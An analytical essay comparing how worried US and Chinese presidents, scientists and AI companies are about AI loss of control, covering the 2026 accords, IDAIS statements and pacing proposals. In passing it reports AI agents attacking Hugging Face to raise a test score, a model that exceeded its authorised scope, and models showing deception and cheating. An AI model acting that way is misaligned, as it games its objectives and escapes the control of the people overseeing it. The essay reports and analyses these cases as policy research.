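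Five days later Trump changed direction again, at least formally. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". By the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump acknowledged some risk.

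The Accord is not much evidence of what the president believes. He would have little reason to create a special force for a subject he considered a hoax, so his view may have changed. But he may also have wanted to look active after a summer of accidents, and the companies wanted some of these measures too.

### How the answer changes with the date

The comparison between the two presidents comes out differently depending on when someone makes it:

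| Date | American president | Xi | Who sounded more worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden's order covers models that evade human control; his officials hold talks in Geneva | Agrees with Biden to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands | United States |
| First half of 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Asks for the "controllability" of AI | China, slightly |
| July 2026 | Trump has signed the June order on frontier models | Calls for measures to "forestall loss of control" | China |
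| September 2026 | Trump writes of a "hoax", then signs the Accord | Wants AI "always under human control" | China, by a wide margin before the Accord |
| November 2026 | Trump says "we have to be careful" | Repeats the call for human control | China, narrowly |

The largest change on the American side came from the 2024 election, which replaced a president who wanted talks about the dangers of AI with one who at first dismissed them. Xi held office throughout. An observer who compared "Washington" with "Beijing" before and after the election would have found that the US had gone from the more worried country to the less worried one. But AI was a minor issue in the campaign, so the result is very weak evidence of how worried Americans were.

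The American position could easily change again, because another president could revoke Trump's orders as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. Xi's views might last longer, because he faces no competitive election and his speeches serve as instructions to ministries and companies. This also gives his words somewhat more weight than the same words from an American president, whose officials may argue about them in public. Similar arguments may go on inside the Politburo, but outsiders rarely hear about them.

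### Is Beijing sincere?

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, doubts that Beijing will negotiate on AI safety in good faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that China's leaders worry mainly about falling further behind the United States, which he thought was about eight months ahead, and that they see safety talks as a way to get American technology. He writes that at the only earlier meeting, in 2024, the US sent technical experts to explain the risks that the two countries shared, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips.

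McGuire also draws on the history of arms control. Chinese military strategists have described it as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the US contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. American and Soviet leaders reached their first agreements on nuclear weapons in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides. China's leaders have had no such experience. McGuire expects them to treat any limit on AI as arms control, and therefore to avoid limits or break them. He recommends a narrow dialogue on safety and much tighter export controls, so that China falls far enough behind to want restrictions on American AI.

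The history is the strongest part of McGuire's case and a good reason to doubt that China would accept binding limits, but it is less useful for judging whether Xi is worried. A government could fear losing control of AI and still refuse a treaty that left it permanently behind. The 2024 meeting is also a single case, and the Chinese delegation's complaints about chips show what it wanted most without showing how it viewed the danger. McGuire wrote before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, so he could not take account of the July speeches. Those speeches do not refute him, though, since they do not commit China to any limit.

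Others see a real shift. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that China "is growing more concerned" about loss of control and is closely watching accidents such as the Hugging Face attack. An American official told the newspaper that an alarming article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, matched private thinking inside Xi's government. The official's account would be valuable evidence if true, because private views are harder to fake than speeches. But the official was anonymous, and officials who favour talks with China have a reason to describe it as worried.

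Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security accepts that the Party would not want an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule. But he calls it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, especially while it believes it is behind. That fear could just as well lead China to tighten its own rules and ignore everyone else's.

Lu and Chan also disagree about how the technological gap affects Beijing. Lu thinks Chinese leaders talk more about safety because their models are catching up. Chan thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement because it appears to be falling behind, and McGuire's plan depends on a similar effect. Both explanations can be right if one applies to speeches and the other to negotiations. The timing also differs. Lu was writing in July, around the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, and Chan was speaking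 in September, after the leading American companies had begun using their best models to help train the next ones.

This test should apply to Washington as well as Beijing. Like Beijing, Trump has refused to slow his country's AI development because the other country might win. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought before the September summit that a stalemate with few guardrails "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine".

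### What either leader has given up

Xi has given up little by making these statements. The training places and the new international organisation will cost money, but they also spread Chinese technology and influence, and China would probably have wanted them even without any fear of AI. He asked for laws and monitoring, but companies would bear most of the cost, and Lu found in July that China still imposed only modest requirements on its most capable general-purpose models. China does have a process for governing the release of these models, but its AI rules began with political content, so the process is not good evidence of concern about loss of control.

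The best candidate for a politically difficult step by Trump is his reversal in the summer of 2026. He had made a point of removing Biden's rules, so supporting even a loose framework meant partly contradicting himself and annoying allies who oppose regulation. The political risk was real but small, since the Accord asks companies to make the effort and appointing someone to lead a new force is easy. His most consequential act on the subject remains his January 2025 repeal of Biden's rules, which removed a safeguard.

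Biden's order was a somewhat more credible sign of concern than anything Xi or Trump has done since, because it placed legal duties on American companies during a race with China. But companies mostly had to test and report, and the order did not stop anyone from building a more powerful model.

Nobody can recall every copy of an open model once a company has published it, so a leader who feared loss of control might want to keep the most capable models private. Doing so would hurt China, because free models are a large part of its appeal to developing countries. In Shanghai, Xi instead encouraged open source. Arcesati mentions media reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of its models, but if it does, the reason could be to stop foreigners from copying Chinese technology. A rule that kept dangerous models from Chinese users as well as foreign ones would be much better evidence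 of fear than a rule that only stopped exports.

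## Do the scientists who advise each government differ?

Neither Xi nor Trump has the expertise to judge whether AI might escape human control, so it matters which scientists they listen to. These are often scientists with a channel to the decision maker, such as an official post or a private briefing, rather than those with the most public standing, whom journalists quote and conferences invite. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for research behind modern AI, has as much public standing as any living computer scientist but holds no post in the US government. Zheng Nanning is little known outside China, yet he briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025.

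The best-known scientists who worry about loss of control hold similar views on it in both countries, and several have signed the same statements. They differ more in how close they are to political leaders.

### Chinese scientists and their channels

Six prominent Chinese experts have very different links to officials:

| Expert | Main posts | Known channel |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng Nanning | Academician; former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University | Briefed the Politburo in April 2025 |
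| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University | Adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; CnAISDA |
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner; dean of Tsinghua's College of AI | CnAISDA; met a Politburo member in July 2025 |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Lab | Runs a state-backed laboratory |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | CnAISDA; co-led a report for a conference that the internet regulator organises |
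| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of a Tsinghua AI institute; former president of Baidu | Mostly indirect, through international scientific dialogues |

Zheng had the most senior audience. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, three months after his briefing, he argued that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself. Once AI directed its own training, he said, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". His worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

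The official summary of the April session gives Xi's remarks and not Zheng's, so it doesn't show whether the Politburo heard the same warning. Only one slide of the July talk dealt with safety and governance. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some Chinese experts discuss safety partly to be seen among the world's far-sighted technologists, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Zheng's interest was recent, though someone who has already briefed the Politburo has less need to impress foreigners.

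Zhou has devoted more resources to acting on his views. His "45-degree law" holds that safety should advance as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. In 2025 his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or carries out AI research beyond human control. They also tested 18 models for signs of these dangers. An official from China's main planning agency praised the 45-degree law at that year's conference, so the idea has reached at least one ministry. Zhou presents his laboratory's SafeWork-R1 model as an example of building safety in from the start, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds no obvious fundamental difference between its training and the standard methods.

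Yao warned in 2025 of "existential risks" from AI. That July he and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members. Chen is a former president of Tsinghua, where Yao works. According to the official account, Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", but the account does not specify which risks they discussed.

Xue is a scholar of public policy, so he is more of an authority on institutions than on how AI systems behave. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he complained that international agreements on AI were "fragmented", according to MIRI. Zeng, on the same panel, said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Zeng is the most alarmed of the six, and he signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. He has channels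 to the regulator and the United Nations, but there is no public evidence that he has briefed the Politburo.

Xue, Yao and Zeng all help lead CnAISDA (the China AI Safety and Development Association), a coalition of research institutions. Its founders introduced it in Paris in February 2025, some months before the founding date MIRI gives. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry in the late 2010s. They had help from Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who knew how to deal with both Chinese officials and foreigners.

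An official confirmed in July 2025 that CnAISDA had government support. This gives the association real access to government, but that access has produced little on loss of control. A revised set of voluntary commitments for companies, released at the association's first large public event, mentioned risks in "frontier fields" without defining them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the added emphasis on frontier risks as marginal.

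### Chinese scientists who are less worried

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is more relaxed. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about a machine "superbrain" that would be less narrow-minded than humanity. He admitted that he might be too optimistic, and in 2023 he signed the same letter as Zeng. But in 2025 he argued that people should respond to the risks by speeding up defences, not by slowing AI down. He compared AI to a spear, and said that people who fear it is too sharp should build a stronger shield rather than blunt it. Huang has usually expected AI to match people across most tasks in about 2045, which would leave two decades to build defences.

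So Huang discounts the urgency of loss of control more than the danger. The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, similarly gave loss of control "medium-low priority" in November 2025 because it was unlikely in the near term. Huang's academy has also published little safety research, which suggests that he has not made it a priority either.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, is harder to classify. He remarked in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about the difficulty of controlling neural networks, so he was using "control" in the loose sense that covers unreliable products, though out of context the remark sounds more alarming than anything Yao or Zeng has said. On other occasions he has warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is also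 chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise danger.

### The World Internet Conference report

In November 2025, the World Internet Conference published the longest recent statement by Chinese experts, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. They judged that AI might threaten international peace "and even human survival". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they also described scenarios in which people lose control as AI approaches superintelligence. They wanted countries to share tests and early warnings under the United Nations, and to agree on emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments or stop a model's deployment.

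These passages take up a small part of the report, and much of the rest concerns fraud, deepfakes, unequal access to AI and American export controls. Zeng and colleagues cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but over 60% of the incidents involved weaknesses in robustness and digital security, privacy and human rights, or transparency and accountability. The rise is therefore poor evidence about loss of control.

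The range of contributors also makes it hard to say whose view this is. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the other contributors included employees of Alibaba, Tencent, telecoms companies and state media. Few of them probably share Zeng's belief that extinction is a short-term risk. The text is better evidence of what a broad group of Chinese institutions would put their names to than of any one contributor's view.

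The report may matter more as a way to reach the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, which organises the conference. Concordia AI thinks the report could shape the regulator's views. But it also found that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. In November 2025, at least, the experts were on the programme but did not have the politicians' attention.

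### American scientists and the White House

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are usually cited as the worried scientists on the American side, but only Russell works in the United States, at the University of California, Berkeley. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and Bengio teaches in Montréal. Counting all three as American elites overstates how much of the alarm comes from inside the country.

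Bengio has become more worried as evidence has accumulated. In February 2026 he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some frontier models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (such as knowing when they were being tested). Other eminent scientists disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has spent most of his career in the US, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival.

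The people Trump chose for White House technology posts came from business and law, not from AI research. Michael Kratsios, who became director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025, had studied politics and worked for investment and technology companies. In September 2025, he told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised international control of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The January 2025 order that re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology made the holders of these two posts its co-chairs. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, is a lawyer.

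In August 2025 Sacks wrote that "doomer" predictions, in which the leading AI model would improve itself and quickly become superintelligent, had been wrong. Two weeks earlier, in Shanghai, Zheng had warned about self-improvement. Sacks advised the president on AI and Zheng had briefed the Politburo on it, so their roles and the dates of their remarks are fairly comparable, and Zheng was clearly the more worried. But this compares only one remark from each man. Sacks was also writing almost a year before the Hugging Face attack, and he may have changed his mind since.

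The White House science office had a similar emphasis in 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the office, spoke at a UN meeting about adoption, economic growth and preserving liberty. In the consultations before that meeting, most groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked capacity-building first. So some of the difference between Strickland and Bengio is the usual one between a government and its outside experts, and would exist in many countries.

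Hinton briefed members of Congress in September 2026, which is the nearest American equivalent to Zheng's session with the Politburo. But Congress does not run the executive, whereas the Politburo directs the whole Chinese state. Politicians who choose to hear Hinton may also be worried already. In 2025 he met Chen, a member of China's ruling body, and on the same trip he met a vice-minister of science.

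Other Americans have taken the argument to China without holding any official position. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to make "the American case" on loss of control. Steven Kelly had twice served on the staff of the National Security Council and Mark Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, but by then all three worked for nonprofits. Chinese listeners could easily have mistaken their case for Washington's. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren also mention a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had a standing effort to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. If the report is right, someone in the administration was receiving technical advice on the subject that outsiders could not see.

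### The joint statements

The best evidence that scientists in the two countries share the same worries comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started these meetings in October 2023, and each of the five so far has ended with a signed statement:

| Meeting | On loss of control | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Future AI "may escape human control altogether" | Coordinated safety research and regulation |
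| Beijing, March 2024 | AI must not copy or improve itself without people, seek power or deceive its makers | A ban on systems that cross these red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | A danger alongside malicious use | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems already undermine their makers' control | Safety checks, red lines that others can verify, AI that is safe by design |
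| London, April 2026 | A further challenge after cyberattacks and biological misuse | Protection of infrastructure, stronger safeguards, better testing |

The Oxford wording comes from CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, and the Venice text is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

The Shanghai statement deals most directly with loss of control. Signatories had earlier written mostly about the future, but in 2025 they declared that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' controls. They asked governments to require developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards. They also wanted an international body to help set and verify limits on what AI may do, and more research into systems designed to be safe from the start.

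IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for Shanghai, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao, Xue, Fu and Zhang Ya-Qin. Zhou attended, and his laboratory helped host the meeting, but he is not on the list. The list shows a difference in access to government. Two of the Chinese signatories worked for CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, while none of the Americans is listed with a federal government post. After the meeting, the scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials.

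The message also reached ordinary Chinese readers. *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* ("'AI godfather' Hinton, Yao and other scientists"; Gu, 2025), an article on the state-media site Huanqiu, discussed the risk of *shikong* (loss of control) from AI that might exceed human intelligence. It appeared a year before Xi used the word about AI in public. The scientists may have helped make the term acceptable in Chinese politics, but the order of events alone is weak evidence that Xi took it from them.

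In London the group turned to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with minimal technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories mentioned loss of control as one of the problems that would come later. This does not necessarily mean they had become less worried about it, since states that distrust each other may find it easier to cooperate against criminals than to limit their own most advanced systems.

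Like open letters, these statements can't show what the average scientist thinks, because the organisers invited people who cared about extreme risks. The same names also appear in other documents. Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they sit with Bengio, Xue and Zhou on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), a scientific agreement on safety research. Treating each document as new evidence of Chinese concern therefore mostly means counting Yao several times.

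The statements show that some very senior scientists in China will publicly endorse the same warnings as their Western colleagues. Both groups signed the same text, so translation is less of a problem than it is with official speeches.

### What surveys can add

A random sample of AI researchers in both countries would be much better evidence of average opinion. The best-known survey with a breakdown by country is Grace and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). In 2016 they contacted researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those asked. The median respondent with a first degree from China expected machines to outperform people at every task within 28 years, compared with 76 years for the median respondent with a first degree from the US.

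The large gap doesn't show that Chinese researchers were more worried, because someone may expect powerful AI soon and look forward to it, as Huang did in 2015. Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they had studied as undergraduates, so a graduate of Peking University working in California counted as Chinese. The survey also predates ChatGPT by six years. A useful survey today would cover researchers who work in each country and include questions on how likely they think loss of control is and what they would give up to prevent it. Without one, nobody can say with much confidence which country's scientists are more worried on average.

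### Belief or access?

Among scientists who have spoken up, the main difference appears to be access to government. Yao and Bengio have endorsed the same warnings several times. Yao helps lead a government-backed institute and has met a member of the Politburo, while Bengio chairs an international report to which the US nominated no adviser. Zheng and Xue also have channels to China's government, and no worried scientist is publicly known to have similar channels to Trump's White House.

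The American gap is partly due to timing, because Biden's order on AI had covered loss of control. Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office for part of Biden's term, discussed AI safety as a private expert at a forum Concordia AI hosted in Shanghai in 2026. The election changed whom the president listened to much more than it changed what American scientists believed.

Access also doesn't guarantee influence. Arcesati, writing in DigiChina, doubts how far China's leaders share the scientists' worries, and that doubt applies here too. Xi may have listened to Zheng and concluded only that AI needs monitoring. Officials can also use respected scientists to make China look responsible abroad while taking little of their advice.

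Chinese scientists' close ties to the state give them access to officials but also limit what they can say. Zhou runs a laboratory that depends on the state, and he would risk a great deal by publicly calling Xi's support for open-source AI dangerous. Hinton, who lives in Toronto, can tell Congress that the president is wrong with much less risk. So when a Chinese scientist with access to officials says little in public, it is hard to tell whether he is unworried or is raising his concerns in private.

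## Do the companies building frontier AI differ?

Company chiefs can act on the danger more directly than scientists or presidents can, because they decide what their firms train and release. In 2026 the American chiefs talked far more about loss of control than the Chinese chiefs, who said very little. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote essays about it, and both companies delayed some of their most advanced work. The precautions Chinese companies took that autumn mostly required them to give up less. But the companies differed less in what they did than in what their chiefs said, because the American companies also kept releasing stronger models.

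### What the Americans said

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the letter.

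The signatories asked Washington to back work with other countries on technical tools and rules that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone could sign without thinking that a slowdown was already necessary. The letter is also weak evidence of what the average engineer believes, because Google and Meta alone employ far more people than signed it.

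Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a leading advocate of rapid AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, writing that the leading companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates*, 2026). Within hours Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. Two days later Altman wrote that AI could go very badly in two ways: people could lose control of the future to it, or power could end up with a single person or company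 (recounted in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not join them. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Some of his employees had signed the July letter. They probably worry more than he does, though they did not contradict him outright, because they had asked only for the means to slow down.

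Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also spoke out before Altman did. On 6 September, a few days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and six days before Altman backed Amodei, Pachocki published an essay calling for extreme caution and for voluntary slowdowns until the companies shared safety standards. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a limit until AI is safer") describes this essay and a second one from 22 November.

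### Two ways to slow down

By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to limit AI development, but in different ways. Amodei wanted to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, a Romanian report relaying Politico, he envisions a period of 60 to 90 days in which the most advanced models could not improve their own abilities autonomously.

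Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. His measure of capability would include perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a fixed sample of text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next.

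On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, which are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5 with natural logarithms. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they would be. That range is an extrapolation, and he does not propose it as the ceiling.

A company could stay under the perplexity ceiling and still build something dangerous, because companies improve their models a great deal after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and those gains may not affect the perplexity measured at that stage. Each company also uses different data, so their perplexity scores are not comparable. Pachocki accepts that perplexity would need to be used with other tests. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through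 three pacing proposals, and doubts that all the frontier developers will easily agree on one.

The American companies also disagree about open models. Anthropic did not sign a July open letter defending them. Willison notes that the company published its own position three days later, in which Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models.

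### What the Americans gave up

OpenAI has made the largest sacrifice visible to outsiders. Axios reports that Altman said the July attack had forced the company to pause training its models.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a pause it later said came "at a real competitive cost", Free Press Journal reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

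Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters, relaying the same report, added that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the best evidence of concern from any company in either country, because OpenAI held back a product over a failure of control. But the company also had a commercial reason to wait, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

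OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2, by November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal article, puts the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, so it is unclear how much the pauses cost.

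Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and on 30 November it announced further measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they are willing to hold it back. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* ("Anthropic slows model development and asks for a law") reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, until January 2027. Since mid-October, Anthropic had also given six researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its employees. Digi24 adds that Anthropic delayed the internal use of one frontier model and planned to move another 100 people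 to safety work.

These steps are real but modest. After training a new model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make later ones more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law, although the two rules may not cover exactly the same work. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) ("Fear of losing control") points out that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month as the essay. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, so it could afford a six-week delay.

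Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a careful company that falls behind leaves the frontier to less careful ones and loses its influence over them. This argument is coherent, but it makes caution depend on being ahead. Anthropic was outselling OpenAI when it announced its delay in November, so the delay may reflect its market position as well as its fear.

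### What Chinese companies promised and did

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. An industry alliance close to CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, organised the commitments. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, allow more outside oversight and support research on the safety of agents and robots. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out these promises.

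Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety. However, the commitments are voluntary, and none of the listed promises mentions loss of control by name. The international commitments made in Seoul, which Zhipu AI had signed earlier that year, put more emphasis on defining the level of risk a company should treat as critical.

Promises to be open had limited effect at first. Concordia AI's 2025 report on AI safety in China found that only 3 of 13 leading developers published safety assessments. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that DeepSeek did not appear to have tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it. If DeepSeek does test for frontier risks without publishing the results, as Lee reports, outsiders could not tell a careful release from a careless one. The low count therefore shows that Chinese companies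 disclose little, but it doesn't show how much they test.

Several China specialists attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and described what they learned in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society. They found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, not as a research priority of their own, and that developers already considered the existing rules burdensome. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part of the report, found loss of control "largely absent from lab priorities", though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

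This is the most direct evidence available on what people inside Chinese companies think, but it comes from Graylin's conversations with people he mostly does not name. Some of them wanted the United States to sell them more chips, and told him that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners on safety. Wanting chips gave them a reason to stress how little safety work they could do.

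Paul Triolo, writing in the same publication, was more hopeful. He saw a growing network of institutions that test advanced models, and thought Shanghai AI Lab had begun to treat safety as an engineering problem. Both accounts could be true if the state-backed laboratories and institutes are changing faster than the companies. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could require DeepSeek or Alibaba to submit a model for testing before release.

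The companies took more visible steps that autumn, after Graylin's trip. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted four of them in September and October:

| Company | Step | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Released its GLM-5.3 model in stages | Possibly both misuse and loss of control |
| ByteDance | Set up a new safety department | Depends on what the department does |
| DeepSeek | Worked to reduce reward hacking by agents | Unreliability, and possibly loss of control |
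| Moonshot AI | Limited the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks | Misuse |

DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task properly, is the most relevant to loss of control. OpenAI's agents showed the same kind of behaviour when they attacked Hugging Face to try to score higher on a test. DeepSeek would also want to fix reward hacking for commercial reasons, since an agent that cheats is a bad product.

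The staged release of GLM-5.3 was probably the biggest sacrifice of the four steps, because Zhipu AI competes by making its models widely available. But abandoning a finished model or delaying the next one would be a much bigger sacrifice.

### What the risk monitor measures

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which tests models independently of the companies that build them. It reports results as risk indices and assesses misuse and loss of control separately. Its first-quarter 2026 report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An update in August found that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

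These results describe models, so they can't show whether American or Chinese executives worry more about loss of control. A worried chief executive may release a risky model because the safety team is too small or a rival is about to launch, and an indifferent one may release a model that scores well only because it is too weak to do much harm. The stagnating safety scores do suggest that the industry's worries about loss of control had not led to better safeguards by the spring.

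### How Chinese companies answered the call to slow down

Chinese companies mostly answered Amodei by releasing more models. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia in October, reports that Chinese developers released 16 in a month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on its V4.1 models rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He was one employee, and he objected more to the people proposing it than to the claim that AI might get out of control.

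He had some grounds for distrust. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* says Amodei wanted tighter curbs on Chinese model makers to preserve the American lead. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. From a Chinese company's point of view, Amodei was asking it to slow down while trying to keep it behind, so even a founder who was terrified of loss of control might have refused.

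State newspapers were much more outspoken than the companies. China Daily compared the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times found it suspicious that the same American firms were expanding their computing power, preparing to sell shares and building new models. The second point is fair, but editors at state newspapers do not speak for Liang Wenfeng or anyone else who runs an AI company.

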